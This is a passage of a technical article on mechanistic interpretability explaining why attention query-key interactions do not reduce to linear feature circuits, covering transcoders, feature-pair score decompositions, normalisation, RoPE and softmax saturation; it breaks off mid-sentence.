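# Why query-key interactions in attention do not reduce to linear feature circuits

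## Attention heads, features and feature circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain the computation inside a trained neural network in terms people can understand. The explanation is usually a circuit, a small part of the network, drawn as a graph, that accounts for one behaviour. In a feature circuit, the nodes are features, which are patterns of internal activity that often have a meaning people can state (such as "this word is a Polish surname"). Each edge represents how much one feature raises or lowers another. Researchers mostly study transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token.

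### The residual stream

A transformer maintains one long vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and each layer reads the vector and adds to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

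The model alternates between MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers and attention layers. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Only attention layers move content from one position to another.

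Layers only add to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. Elhage and colleagues point out that the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights therefore gives the strength of the direct connection between the two, however many layers lie in between. They call such products virtual weights.

However, the model normalises the vector before each read, partly by dividing it by a number that depends on the input. (The rest of the normalisation folds into the neighbouring weights.) The division rescales everything a layer reads at that position by the same factor, so it does not change the relative sizes of the contributions. Circuit researchers usually ignore the division or treat the number as a constant.

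### One attention head, from input to output

An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. When a head attends from position $i$ (the query side), it can attend to any position $j \le i$ (the key side).

1. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i$, and multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j$. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers.
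2. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$.
3. Softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value, $v_j$, and takes the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. It multiplies $r_i$ by a matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

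Most implementations also divide the score by a constant, which $W_Q$ can absorb. All of them need a way to represent word order, which these formulas leave out.

There are four weight matrices here, but they only ever act in two pairs. Substituting the definitions gives

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that $W_{QK}$ summarises the QK circuit: it determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, which $W_{OV}$ summarises, determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. In most of their small models the residual stream has 768 dimensions and a head has 64, so both products are 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64. A single head can therefore read and write only a thin slice of the stream.

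One of their examples shows how the QK and OV circuits work together. Tokenisers tend to have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models partly specialise in handling this split. At "R", the QK circuit of such a head matches "R" to an earlier " Ralph", so the head attends there, and the OV circuit uses " Ralph" to raise the probability of "alph".

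Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, what a head copies depends on the attended token and not on the attending one. So a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models. The separation also makes heads easier to analyse, because a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream once the attention pattern is fixed. Researchers therefore often freeze the pattern they observe on a prompt and treat it as a constant.

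### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons are often poor nodes for a circuit because many of them respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. One hypothesized cause is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024) sets out to address. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

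A feature in this sense is a direction, and its activation is the number that gives how strongly it is present at one token position. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a kind of dictionary that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries:

$$x \approx b + \sum_a z_a(x)\, d_a .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $z_a(x)$ is the activation of feature $a$, which is zero for nearly all features on any given input. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. Its activation is the dot product of the encoder vector with $x$, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The decoder vector $d_a$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation, which pushes the dictionary towards using few features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*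 (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE might split the vector at "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and a feature for playing sports. A dictionary has many more features than the vector it reconstructs has entries. Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons.

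SAEs provide the nodes of a feature circuit, but they do less well at providing the edges. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through a layer of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinearity. A standard estimate of this effect is the earlier feature's activation times the gradient of the later feature with respect to it. Because that gradient passes through the neurons, it changes with the input, as the activation does.

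A transcoder replaces an MLP layer's neurons with features. It has the same architecture as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. These features seem to be about as interpretable as an SAE's. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Transcoders have since become standard and much larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 models.

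Transcoders remain approximations, and the part of the output they fail to reconstruct, the error term, can be sizeable. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a variant whose features can each write to several MLP layers. Their largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token position (the average L0), and it left a normalised error of 21.7%.

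There is also some doubt about what the features are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that close to half of the active features in late layers are near-copies of single MLP neurons. The other features varied more between training runs.

### The transcoder edge

With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the effect of one feature on a later one at the same token position takes a few lines to derive. Call the earlier feature $a$ and the later one $b$. Before its threshold, the activation of $b$ is the dot product of its encoder vector $e_b$ with the residual stream, plus a constant. The stream is a sum of everything earlier layers wrote, so the dot product splits into one term per earlier layer. If the transcoder is a good enough stand-in for an earlier MLP layer, that layer's term splits again, into one term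 per feature, because the transcoder's output is itself a sum of decoder vectors scaled by activations. The term that belongs to $a$ at token $t$ is

$$z_a(t)\,\bigl(d_a \cdot e_b\bigr).$$

Dunefsky and colleagues point out that one factor, the activation $z_a(t)$, depends on the prompt, while the other, the dot product $d_a \cdot e_b$, depends only on the transcoders' weights and so is the same for every prompt. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to the input of feature $b$ and an activation of 8 adds 4, whatever else the text contains.

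A connection from feature $a$ to feature $b$ is a linear edge if its contribution to $b$ is $a$'s activation times a weight that does not depend on the input. This contribution is measured before the threshold that determines whether $b$ becomes active, and the definition excludes the rescaling from normalisation. A linear edge covers only the direct effect of $a$ on $b$. Effects that pass through a third feature are represented as a chain of edges.

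A weight that holds across inputs helps answer questions that an experiment on one prompt leaves open. Suppose a researcher intervenes on one prompt and finds that a Polish-surname feature activates some later feature. The result doesn't show whether an English-surname feature would have done the same, or whether there are prompts where the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one stays off. Dunefsky and colleagues use this case to argue that experiments on single prompts cannot support general claims about a model, while averages over many prompts lose the account of any particular one. With a linear edge, a researcher can answer the first question by computing another dot product. The second takes more work, but the researcher can start from a list of the features whose weights are negative.

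They also tested the weights in practice by trying to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. One attempt was on a feature in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. They traced back from a position where it was active to find which earlier features contributed, then used the weights to look up which tokens drive each of those. The tokens were semicolons at the position itself, and years, surnames and an opening parenthesis at positions before it. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons inside citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

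Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) later relied more heavily on the weights in *Circuit Insights*. They write descriptions of features from unusually large weights alone, then run the model only to check that the candidate tokens activate the feature. For features tied to particular tokens, the descriptions match or beat those from methods that need a large dataset and a second language model to interpret it. *Circuit Insights* warns that weights alone can mislead for features that depend on context.

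Fixed weights also have a weakness, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero dot product. Two features that are never active on the same text can therefore have a large weight between them that has no effect. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear link to games. Connections were easier to interpret within a narrow domain. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most connections made sense. Features for the digits of the two numbers fed features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which fed features for sums ending in 5.

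A linear edge gives the effect a feature would have if it were active, but it takes data to find out whether the feature is ever active. The edge's weight is also only as reliable as the dictionary that defines the features. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that many features appear in one training run and not in the next. The edges of such features hold across prompts but perhaps not across transcoders. Linear edges are still the standard that feature circuits aim for. If the activations of a set of features all followed from one another through linear edges, up to each feature's own threshold, the set would be a closed linear circuit, which a researcher could read from the weights once and apply to any text.

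The formula covers only a single token position. In the citation example, the surname and the year were on earlier tokens, so they could affect the semicolon feature only through attention. An OV circuit can carry a feature's content from an earlier token to a later position, or the feature can act through a QK circuit to change where a head attends. To meet the same standard as edges within one position, an edge that passes through attention would have to contribute the source feature's activation times a weight that stays the same when the prompt changes.

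## How an attention score multiplies query-side and key-side features

A feature changes where a head attends by changing the attention score, $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. The score is bilinear in two residual stream vectors, $x_i$ on the query side and $x_j$ on the key side, meaning that it is linear in each when the other is held fixed. Doubling either vector doubles the score, but doubling both multiplies it by four.

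### Multiplying out the score

To rewrite the score in terms of features, replace each vector with its dictionary reconstruction plus whatever the dictionary missed:

$$x_i = \sum_a z_a(i)\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c z_c(j)\, d_c + b + \varepsilon_j .$$

The notation is the same as for SAEs above, with $b$ as the bias and $\varepsilon_i$ as the error term. The query and key sides use the same dictionary, and the letters $a$ and $c$ only distinguish query-side features from key-side ones.

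Each vector now has three parts, so the product has nine kinds of term:

| | Key-side feature | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query-side feature** | feature pair: two activations times a fixed number | one activation times a fixed number, the same for every key position | unexplained |
| **Query-side bias** | one activation times a fixed number, the same for every query position | a constant | unexplained |
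| **Query-side error** | unexplained | unexplained | unexplained |

These terms add up exactly to the attention score. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) split scores into feature pairs in a model trained on the board game Othello. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, did the same for GPT-2 small. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, expanded the scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku and included the bias and error terms.

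The term for one feature pair is

$$z_a(i)\, z_c(j)\, w_{ac}, \qquad \text{where } w_{ac} = d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_c .$$

The number $w_{ac}$ is the pair coefficient. It depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same for every prompt, just like the weight of a linear edge. The pair's contribution to the score is a different matter, because two activations multiply the coefficient and both change with the text. Collecting all the feature pairs that involve query-side feature $a$ gives

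$$z_a(i) \Bigl( \sum_c w_{ac}\, z_c(j) \Bigr).$$

The bracket stands where a linear edge would have its fixed weight, and its value depends on which features are active at position $j$.

The terms that pair a feature with a bias are simpler. When the bias is on the query side, a single activation multiplies a fixed number, so the term is a linear edge, except that it ends at a score instead of a feature. Such terms make a head attend more to certain tokens, whatever the attending token is. Ge and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that attends to square brackets mainly for this reason, and Kamath and colleagues found heads with a general tendency to attend to names. When the bias is on the key side, the term adds the same amount to the score of every key position (leaving normalisation aside), which does not change the softmax output.

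The error terms have no interpretation, and multiplying the two sides increases the share of the score they affect. If the dictionary recovers 90% of what a head reads on each side, the terms without an error cover only about 81% of the score (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). A dictionary that is good enough for tracing value paths may therefore be noticeably worse for explaining scores.

### The "Aunt Sally" example

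Kamath and colleagues studied the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". This requires some head to attend from the last "Aunt" back to "Sally". A head that continues a repeated phrase this way is called an induction head.

This simplified version uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. At the final "Aunt", two query-side features are active: "current token is Aunt", with activation 2, and "expects a name", with activation 1. At "Sally", two key-side features are active: "previous token was Aunt", with activation 2, and "first name", with activation 1. (An earlier attention layer has to supply the previous-token feature, because that information starts one position to the left.) The pair coefficients, which include the usual scaling of the score, are 1.0 for the two Aunt features, 0.5 for "expects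 a name" with "first name", and 0 for the other two pairs. There are no bias or error terms.

| | "previous token was Aunt" (2) | "first name" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **"current token is Aunt" (2)** | 2 × 2 × 1.0 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| **"expects a name" (1)** | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The score is 4.5. Setting the cross terms to zero is a simplification, but it has some support. On a similar prompt about an "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues saw two such matches contribute independently, without strong cross terms.

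If the last word of the prompt changes to "Uncle", "current token is Aunt" is no longer active, and the score for "Sally" falls to 0.5, provided "expects a name" stays at 1. The features at "Sally" have not changed. "Previous token was Aunt" is still active there at strength 2, and its pair coefficient with "current token is Aunt" is still 1.0, but its contribution falls from 4 to 0.

### Credit that adds up to twice the score

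A natural way to measure how much a feature matters is to remove it and see how far the score falls. Removing "current token is Aunt" lowers the score by 4, from 4.5 to 0.5. Removing "previous token was Aunt" on its own also lowers it by 4. Removing either "expects a name" or "first name" on its own lowers it by 0.5. The four reductions add up to 9, which is twice the original score.

This happens whenever a score consists only of feature pairs. Removing either feature in a pair removes their product, so each product gets counted once on the query side and once on the key side. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives the same four credits as removal, because the score is linear in each activation separately. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified a related problem with gradient-based credit in whole attention heads. The credits need not add up to the output, so an explanation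 can over- or underrepresent some heads.

Products with more factors inflate the total credit further. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24, so the three credits sum to 72. An attention head's output also has a third factor, because it depends on the value the head copies as well as on the query and key.

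An obvious repair is to split each product equally between its factors. AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through a transformer from its output to its inputs, does this for the product of query and key. In the "Aunt Sally" example, each Aunt feature would get 2 and each of the other two features 0.25, for a correct total of 4.5. With three factors, though, the split depends on how the computation groups them. You et al. show that computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the factors credits of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6, even though the function and its output are the same. They found the same discrepancy in small image classifiers with linear attention, a variant without softmax that can validly be computed with either grouping.

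A three-way split of 8 each would avoid the dependence on grouping, but even a consistent split hides how the features depend on each other. The feature "current token is Aunt" adds 4 when "previous token was Aunt" is present and 0 when it is absent, and a credit of 2 matches neither. Assigning the credit to the pair is safer. The entries 4 and 0.5 in the table add up to the score with nothing counted twice. Kamath and colleagues report their results this way, as a list of feature-pair contributions that they call QK attributions.

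### Why a pair is not two edges

The pair of Aunt features behaves like a logical AND. If each feature is either absent or active at strength 2, the pair contributes 4 to the score when both are present and 0 otherwise. Two ordinary edges into the score, one from each feature, cannot reproduce this. Neither feature contributes anything alone, so each edge would have to contribute 0, and their sum would be 0, not 4, when both features are present.

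The comparison with AND is loose because the product also depends on how active the features are. Activations of 4 and 1 give a product of 4, as do 2 and 2, while 4 and 4 give 16.

Feature circuits can compute an AND when both inputs arrive at the same token position, where they feed a feature that researchers can examine. Suppose a transcoder feature receives 2 from each of two earlier features and needs more than 3 to become active. Both edges are linear, but the threshold makes the feature respond only when both inputs are present. This is why a closed linear circuit allows each feature its own threshold. In an attention head, the two features are at different positions and interact only in the score, which has no threshold, and no feature in the dictionary represents the match.

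Adding a node for every feature pair, with an activation equal to the product of the two features' activations, formally restores linearity. The score is then a weighted sum of these nodes, with the pair coefficients as fixed weights. The drawback is the large number of nodes required.

### How many pairs there are

With 100 active features on each side, one head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature-pair terms for a single pair of positions. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, counting each token's attention to itself, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads. That comes to about 7.3 billion terms for one short prompt.

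The table of coefficients is also large. Pairing a dictionary of 24,576 features with itself gives 24,576² (about 604 million) coefficients per head, or about 87 billion across 144 heads.

Each pair coefficient is the dot product of two vectors, $W_Q d_a$ and $W_K d_c$, which have 64 entries each in GPT-2 small. About 3.1 million numbers therefore determine all 604 million coefficients of a head, and any coefficient can be computed when needed. So the main difficulty is finding the coefficients that matter.

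The head's small number of dimensions makes that search harder. With 24,576 query vectors and as many key vectors in 64 dimensions, nearly every query vector overlaps somewhat with nearly every key vector. If their directions were random, the cosine between two of them would typically have a magnitude of about 0.125, compared with 0.036 in the 768-dimensional residual stream. Interference already clutters the weights between transcoder features, and it should therefore be worse inside a head.

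Elhage and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2021 with tokens instead of features. They could write out a one-layer model's attention circuits as tables of token pairs, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table had some 2.5 billion entries. They concluded that the algorithm was no longer a mystery but was far too large for anyone to hold in mind. Later researchers have mostly narrowed the search. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms on a given prompt by size. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces SAE features with units obtained by factorising the model's weight matrices and, for each head, screens a 16-by-16 table of fixed coefficients for pairs of these units.

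### Normalisation, biases and position

The derivation so far assumes that one fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ acts directly on the residual stream, but real models differ from this in several ways.

**Layer normalisation.** A score reads from two positions, and the model normalises the vector at each of them. The score therefore has two input-dependent divisors, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, and a feature pair contributes

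$$\frac{z_a(i)\, z_c(j)\, w_{ac}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_j}.$$

All the feature pairs in one score share these divisors, so they can be compared with each other, but comparisons between scores are less reliable. If an unrelated feature at "Sally" were strong enough to double $\sigma_j$, the score would drop from 4.5 to 2.25 even though the four activations and their coefficients stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues deal with this by replacing the normalisation with a linear approximation before computing the terms.

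Some recent models add a second normalisation, QK-Norm, which is harder to ignore. It rescales each query and key to a standard length just before the dot product, to stop scores from growing too large during training. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao et al., 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it. If there are no biases, doubling all the query-side activations would double the score under the plain formula, but leaves it essentially unchanged under QK-Norm. A query-side feature that matches nothing on the key side can still lower the score, because it lengthens the query and so increases the divisor. The pair coefficients still describe the dot product of the original query and key, but the score is no longer bilinear.

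The lengths that QK-Norm removes carry information in ordinary models. Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths between texts in models with 190 million parameters, keeping the directions fixed. The prediction loss rose by 0.188 in the model with standard attention and by only 0.00012 in the one with QK-Norm. Their proposed replacement passes the residual stream through sines and cosines before computing queries and keys, so the score would not split into feature pairs at all. It reached a lower loss than either alternative at every size they tried, up to 7 billion parameters.

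Many models add constant vectors, called biases, to the query and the key. O'Desky (2026) proves in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* that any score of this form splits in exactly one way into a bilinear part, a linear part for each side, and a constant. The biases therefore add terms of the kinds already in the table and don't change the pair coefficients. Elhage and colleagues suggest handling them by adding a dimension to the residual stream that always equals one.

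How position affects the coefficients of feature pairs depends on how the model encodes it. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the residual stream contains position vectors as well as features. The attention score then includes terms that pair positions with features and with other positions, but the coefficient of a given feature pair is the same at every distance. ALiBi, used in the BLOOM models, subtracts a penalty from the score proportional to the distance between the two tokens, which also leaves the feature-pair coefficients unchanged.

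Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which are common in current models, do change them. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into twos and rotates each two by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model takes the dot product, only the difference between the two rotations remains, so the pair coefficient becomes

$$w_{ac}(i-j) = d_a^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K\, d_c ,$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance. Each feature pair now has a curve in place of a single number. In a simple case, where the two features interact through just one rotating two and it turns by 0.1 radians per token, a coefficient of 1.0 at distance zero falls to 0.54 at ten tokens, to about zero at sixteen and to −1.0 at thirty-one. The same match between features would then attract attention nearby and repel it further away. A real head with 64 dimensions adds up 32 such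 curves, with rates that usually run from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001. Some models rotate only part of the head: according to O'Desky, Pythia-70M applies RoPE to a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the rest still contribute a fixed amount.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, keep a single $W_{QK}$ per head by shifting each token's vector to account for the biases and rotating it to account for RoPE. They prove that the original matrix then gives the correct score. The proof requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank, and in practice they must also be far enough from losing rank for the calculation to be numerically stable, which the researchers checked in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. With this method, analysts can decompose one matrix per head instead of one per distance, but the pair coefficients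 still depend on distance because the feature vectors now rotate with token position.

RoPE complicates weight-based analysis less than QK-Norm does, because a researcher can still compute every coefficient from the weights and the distance between the two tokens. QK-Norm makes the effect of a feature pair also depend on everything else in the query and the key.

### Is multiplication the real obstacle?

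Bilinear MLPs let us test whether multiplying features is enough to make a circuit unreadable outside attention. Many current models use gated MLP layers, which compute two linear functions of the input, apply a nonlinearity to one of them, and multiply the results entry by entry. A bilinear MLP is the same layer without the nonlinearity. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that removing the nonlinearity leaves language modeling loss unchanged for the same training time and makes it marginally worse for the same amount of data.

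For any chosen output direction, such as the encoder vector of a later feature, the output of a bilinear MLP is $x^\top Q x$. The matrix $Q$ comes from the weights and lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts, much as $W_{QK}$ does for a head. Here, however, the same vector $x$ appears on both sides. Swapping the two sides changes nothing, so only the symmetric part of $Q$ matters, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_k$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. In terms of these,

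$$x^\top Q x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (v_k \cdot x)^2 .$$

No cross terms remain. Each eigenvector contributes its fixed eigenvalue times the square of a single number, and often only a few eigenvalues are large.

An AND also fits into this form, because a product is a difference of two squares:

$$uv = \tfrac14 (u+v)^2 - \tfrac14 (u-v)^2 .$$

The product $uv$ equals $\frac{1}{4}[(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2]$. If $u$ and $v$ are both 2, the squares are 16 and 0 and the result is 4. If one is 2 and the other is 0, the squares are both 4 and cancel. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One of its features is active on words like "not" and flips the expected sentiment of the next word from negative to positive. It requires both a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature as inputs, and neither has much effect alone. Its interaction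 matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates the two eigenvectors about equally, so they cancel, while adding negation strongly activates the positive one. These two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 when the feature is active.

They chose that circuit because it was clear, but low rank seems to be widespread. In three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. The correlations were generally lower on other inputs. They also tried the method on a puzzle with a known answer, an image classifier whose labels depend on similarity to a hidden target image. An earlier solution for a conventional network needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear version,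 the leading eigenvector was enough to compute the hidden similarity rule.

The evidence comes from fairly small models, and the method needs meaningful output directions to start from, which in deep models means SAE features. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to have a single meaning. Still, the results are good evidence that multiplication alone does not prevent researchers from reading a circuit from the weights. Multiplication rules out linear edges, but researchers can use fixed quadratic ones instead.

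One difference between attention and a bilinear MLP is that the vectors on the two sides of $W_{QK}$ come from different positions, so swapping them matters. A head that matches "current token is Aunt" on the query side with "previous token was Aunt" on the key side attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". With the roles reversed, it would attend from "Sally" to an "Aunt", which is a different behaviour with its own coefficient. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found that most are more symmetric than random matrices and some are almost entirely symmetric, but the antisymmetric part is generally not zero.

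Researchers can get around this with the singular value decomposition, which gives each direction a separate version for each side:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is a fixed singular value, unrelated to the divisors above, and a GPT-2 small head has at most 64 terms. Each term is a product of two numbers from two positions rather than a square, and this asymmetry makes heads harder to analyse. Analysis is still possible because the directions and their strengths are as fixed as those of a bilinear MLP.

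The other, more serious difference is that a head never adds its score to the residual stream. A bilinear MLP adds its products directly to the residual stream, where fixed weights map them to later features, so the quadratic description covers the whole path from one set of features to the next. In a head, softmax combines the score with the scores of all the other positions the head could attend to, and the score affects the head's output only through the resulting attention weights.

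## How softmax ties each attention weight to every other position

For a fixed query position, we can drop the index $i$ from the softmax formula, so that position $j$ has score $s_j$ and attention weight

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}} .$$

The numerator depends only on position $j$, but the denominator includes every position the head can attend to. A position can therefore lose attention because its own score fell or because some other score rose.

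### Competition in the "Aunt Sally" example

In the simplified example, the score for "Sally" is 4.5. Suppose the head can attend to two other positions, which score 0.5 and 1.0. The three exponentials are about 90.0, 1.6 and 2.7, so "Sally" gets 90.0 / 94.4, or 95% of the attention.

| | Score for "Sally" | Competing scores | Attention to "Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 4.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 95% |
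| Another position also scores 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5, 1.0, 4.5 | 49% |
| "Current token is Aunt" removed | 0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 | 27% |

In the second row, the same features are active at "Sally" and at the final "Aunt", and each feature pair contributes the same amount to the score as before. The weight on "Sally" is still nearly halved, because of a position that does not appear in the breakdown of its score. The third row assumes that removing the feature leaves the two competitors' scores unchanged. In a real head, those scores would probably change too, since all the scores share one query.

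The ratio between two weights, $A_j / A_k = e^{s_j - s_k}$, depends only on their scores, because the denominator cancels. "Sally" gets about 33 times as much attention as the position that scores 1.0, with or without the extra competitor. Adding a competitor reduces all the existing weights by the same factor.

Prompt length matters for the same reason. If the original prompt had 1,000 more positions, each scoring 0, each would get little attention, but together they would cut the weight on "Sally" from 95% to 8%. To keep 95% of the attention when $n$ other positions all have the same score, a position must score $\ln(19n)$ higher than they do. That is 3.6 higher for two other positions and 9.9 higher for 1,000.

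### The derivative of softmax

The effect of a small change in one score on one weight is

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_k} = \begin{cases} A_j(1 - A_j) & \text{if } k = j, \\ -A_j A_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This follows from the quotient rule. The denominator contributes $-A_j A_k$ in both cases, and the numerator adds $A_j$ when $k = j$.

For "Sally" in the original prompt, the first case gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.044. Raising the score of either competitor lowers the weight on "Sally", at rates of about 0.027 and 0.017. These rates also add up to 0.044, because raising all three scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

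These rates vary with the scores at other positions. Adding the second high-scoring position raises the derivative for "Sally" from 0.044 to 0.25, so the same small change in its score has nearly six times the effect on its attention weight. A pair coefficient fixes how much two active features add to a score, but the effect on the attention weight depends on the rest of the prompt.

### Only differences between positions matter

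Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Differences between scores therefore fully determine the attention pattern, as *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states in a theorem.

*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) points out that the key bias is redundant. Its dot product with the query adds the same amount to the score at every position, which doesn't change the softmax output. The query bias is not redundant, because its dot product with the key varies from position to position.

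The same thing can happen with features. Suppose a key-side feature for "English text" is active at strength 5 on every token, and its pair coefficient with "current token is Aunt" is 1.0. The pair adds 2 × 5 × 1.0 = 10 to all three scores, which become 14.5, 10.5 and 11.0. "Sally" still gets 95% of the attention. Yet in a list of feature pairs sorted by size, this pair would come first, and it would account for more than two thirds of the score. (With RoPE, neither the key bias nor this pair cancels exactly, because the contributions vary with distance.)

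A better approach is to decompose the difference between two scores. Leaving aside normalisation, biases and error terms,

$$\ln \frac{A_j}{A_k} = s_j - s_k = \sum_{a,c} z_a(i)\, w_{ac}\, \bigl[z_c(j) - z_c(k)\bigr].$$

The "English text" pair drops out here because its activation is the same at both positions. This comparison explains exactly why the head prefers position $j$ to position $k$, but it covers only those two positions, and the weight on "Sally" depends on how it compares with every other position.

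### Saturation and missed importance

The derivative $A_j(1 - A_j)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half. It falls to about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99 and vanishes as the weight approaches 0 or 1. Attention is saturated near these extremes, where the softmax is flat. *Echo* (2026) proves that the gradient of the head's output with respect to the whole query also vanishes as attention concentrates on one position.

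This is a problem for methods that use gradients to measure importance. "Current token is Aunt" contributes 4 to the score for "Sally". Multiplying that by the derivative, 0.044, predicts that removing the feature would lower the weight by 18 percentage points, but the weight actually drops by 68 points, from 95% to 27%. If both Aunt features were active at strength 4 instead of 2, their pair would contribute 16, and the gradient would predict a drop of about 0.0005 points when the actual drop would be 73 points. So the feature seems least important when the match is strongest. Gradients also underestimate the effect of a change that would take a position from almost no attention to nearly all of it.

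Researchers often measure a component's importance by activation patching. They run a model on one prompt, replace the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and see how the output changes. This is reliable, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching approximates the result faster by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output. It covers all components with two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one backward pass (which computes the gradients).

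In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One test took activations from a prompt about Beijing and patched them into a matching prompt about which country Barcelona is in. On the largest model, attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Many of these changed an attention weight considerably when patched, as expected from saturation.

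Their correction, part of a method called AtP*, relies on the fact that softmax comes almost immediately after the query and key and is cheap to recompute:

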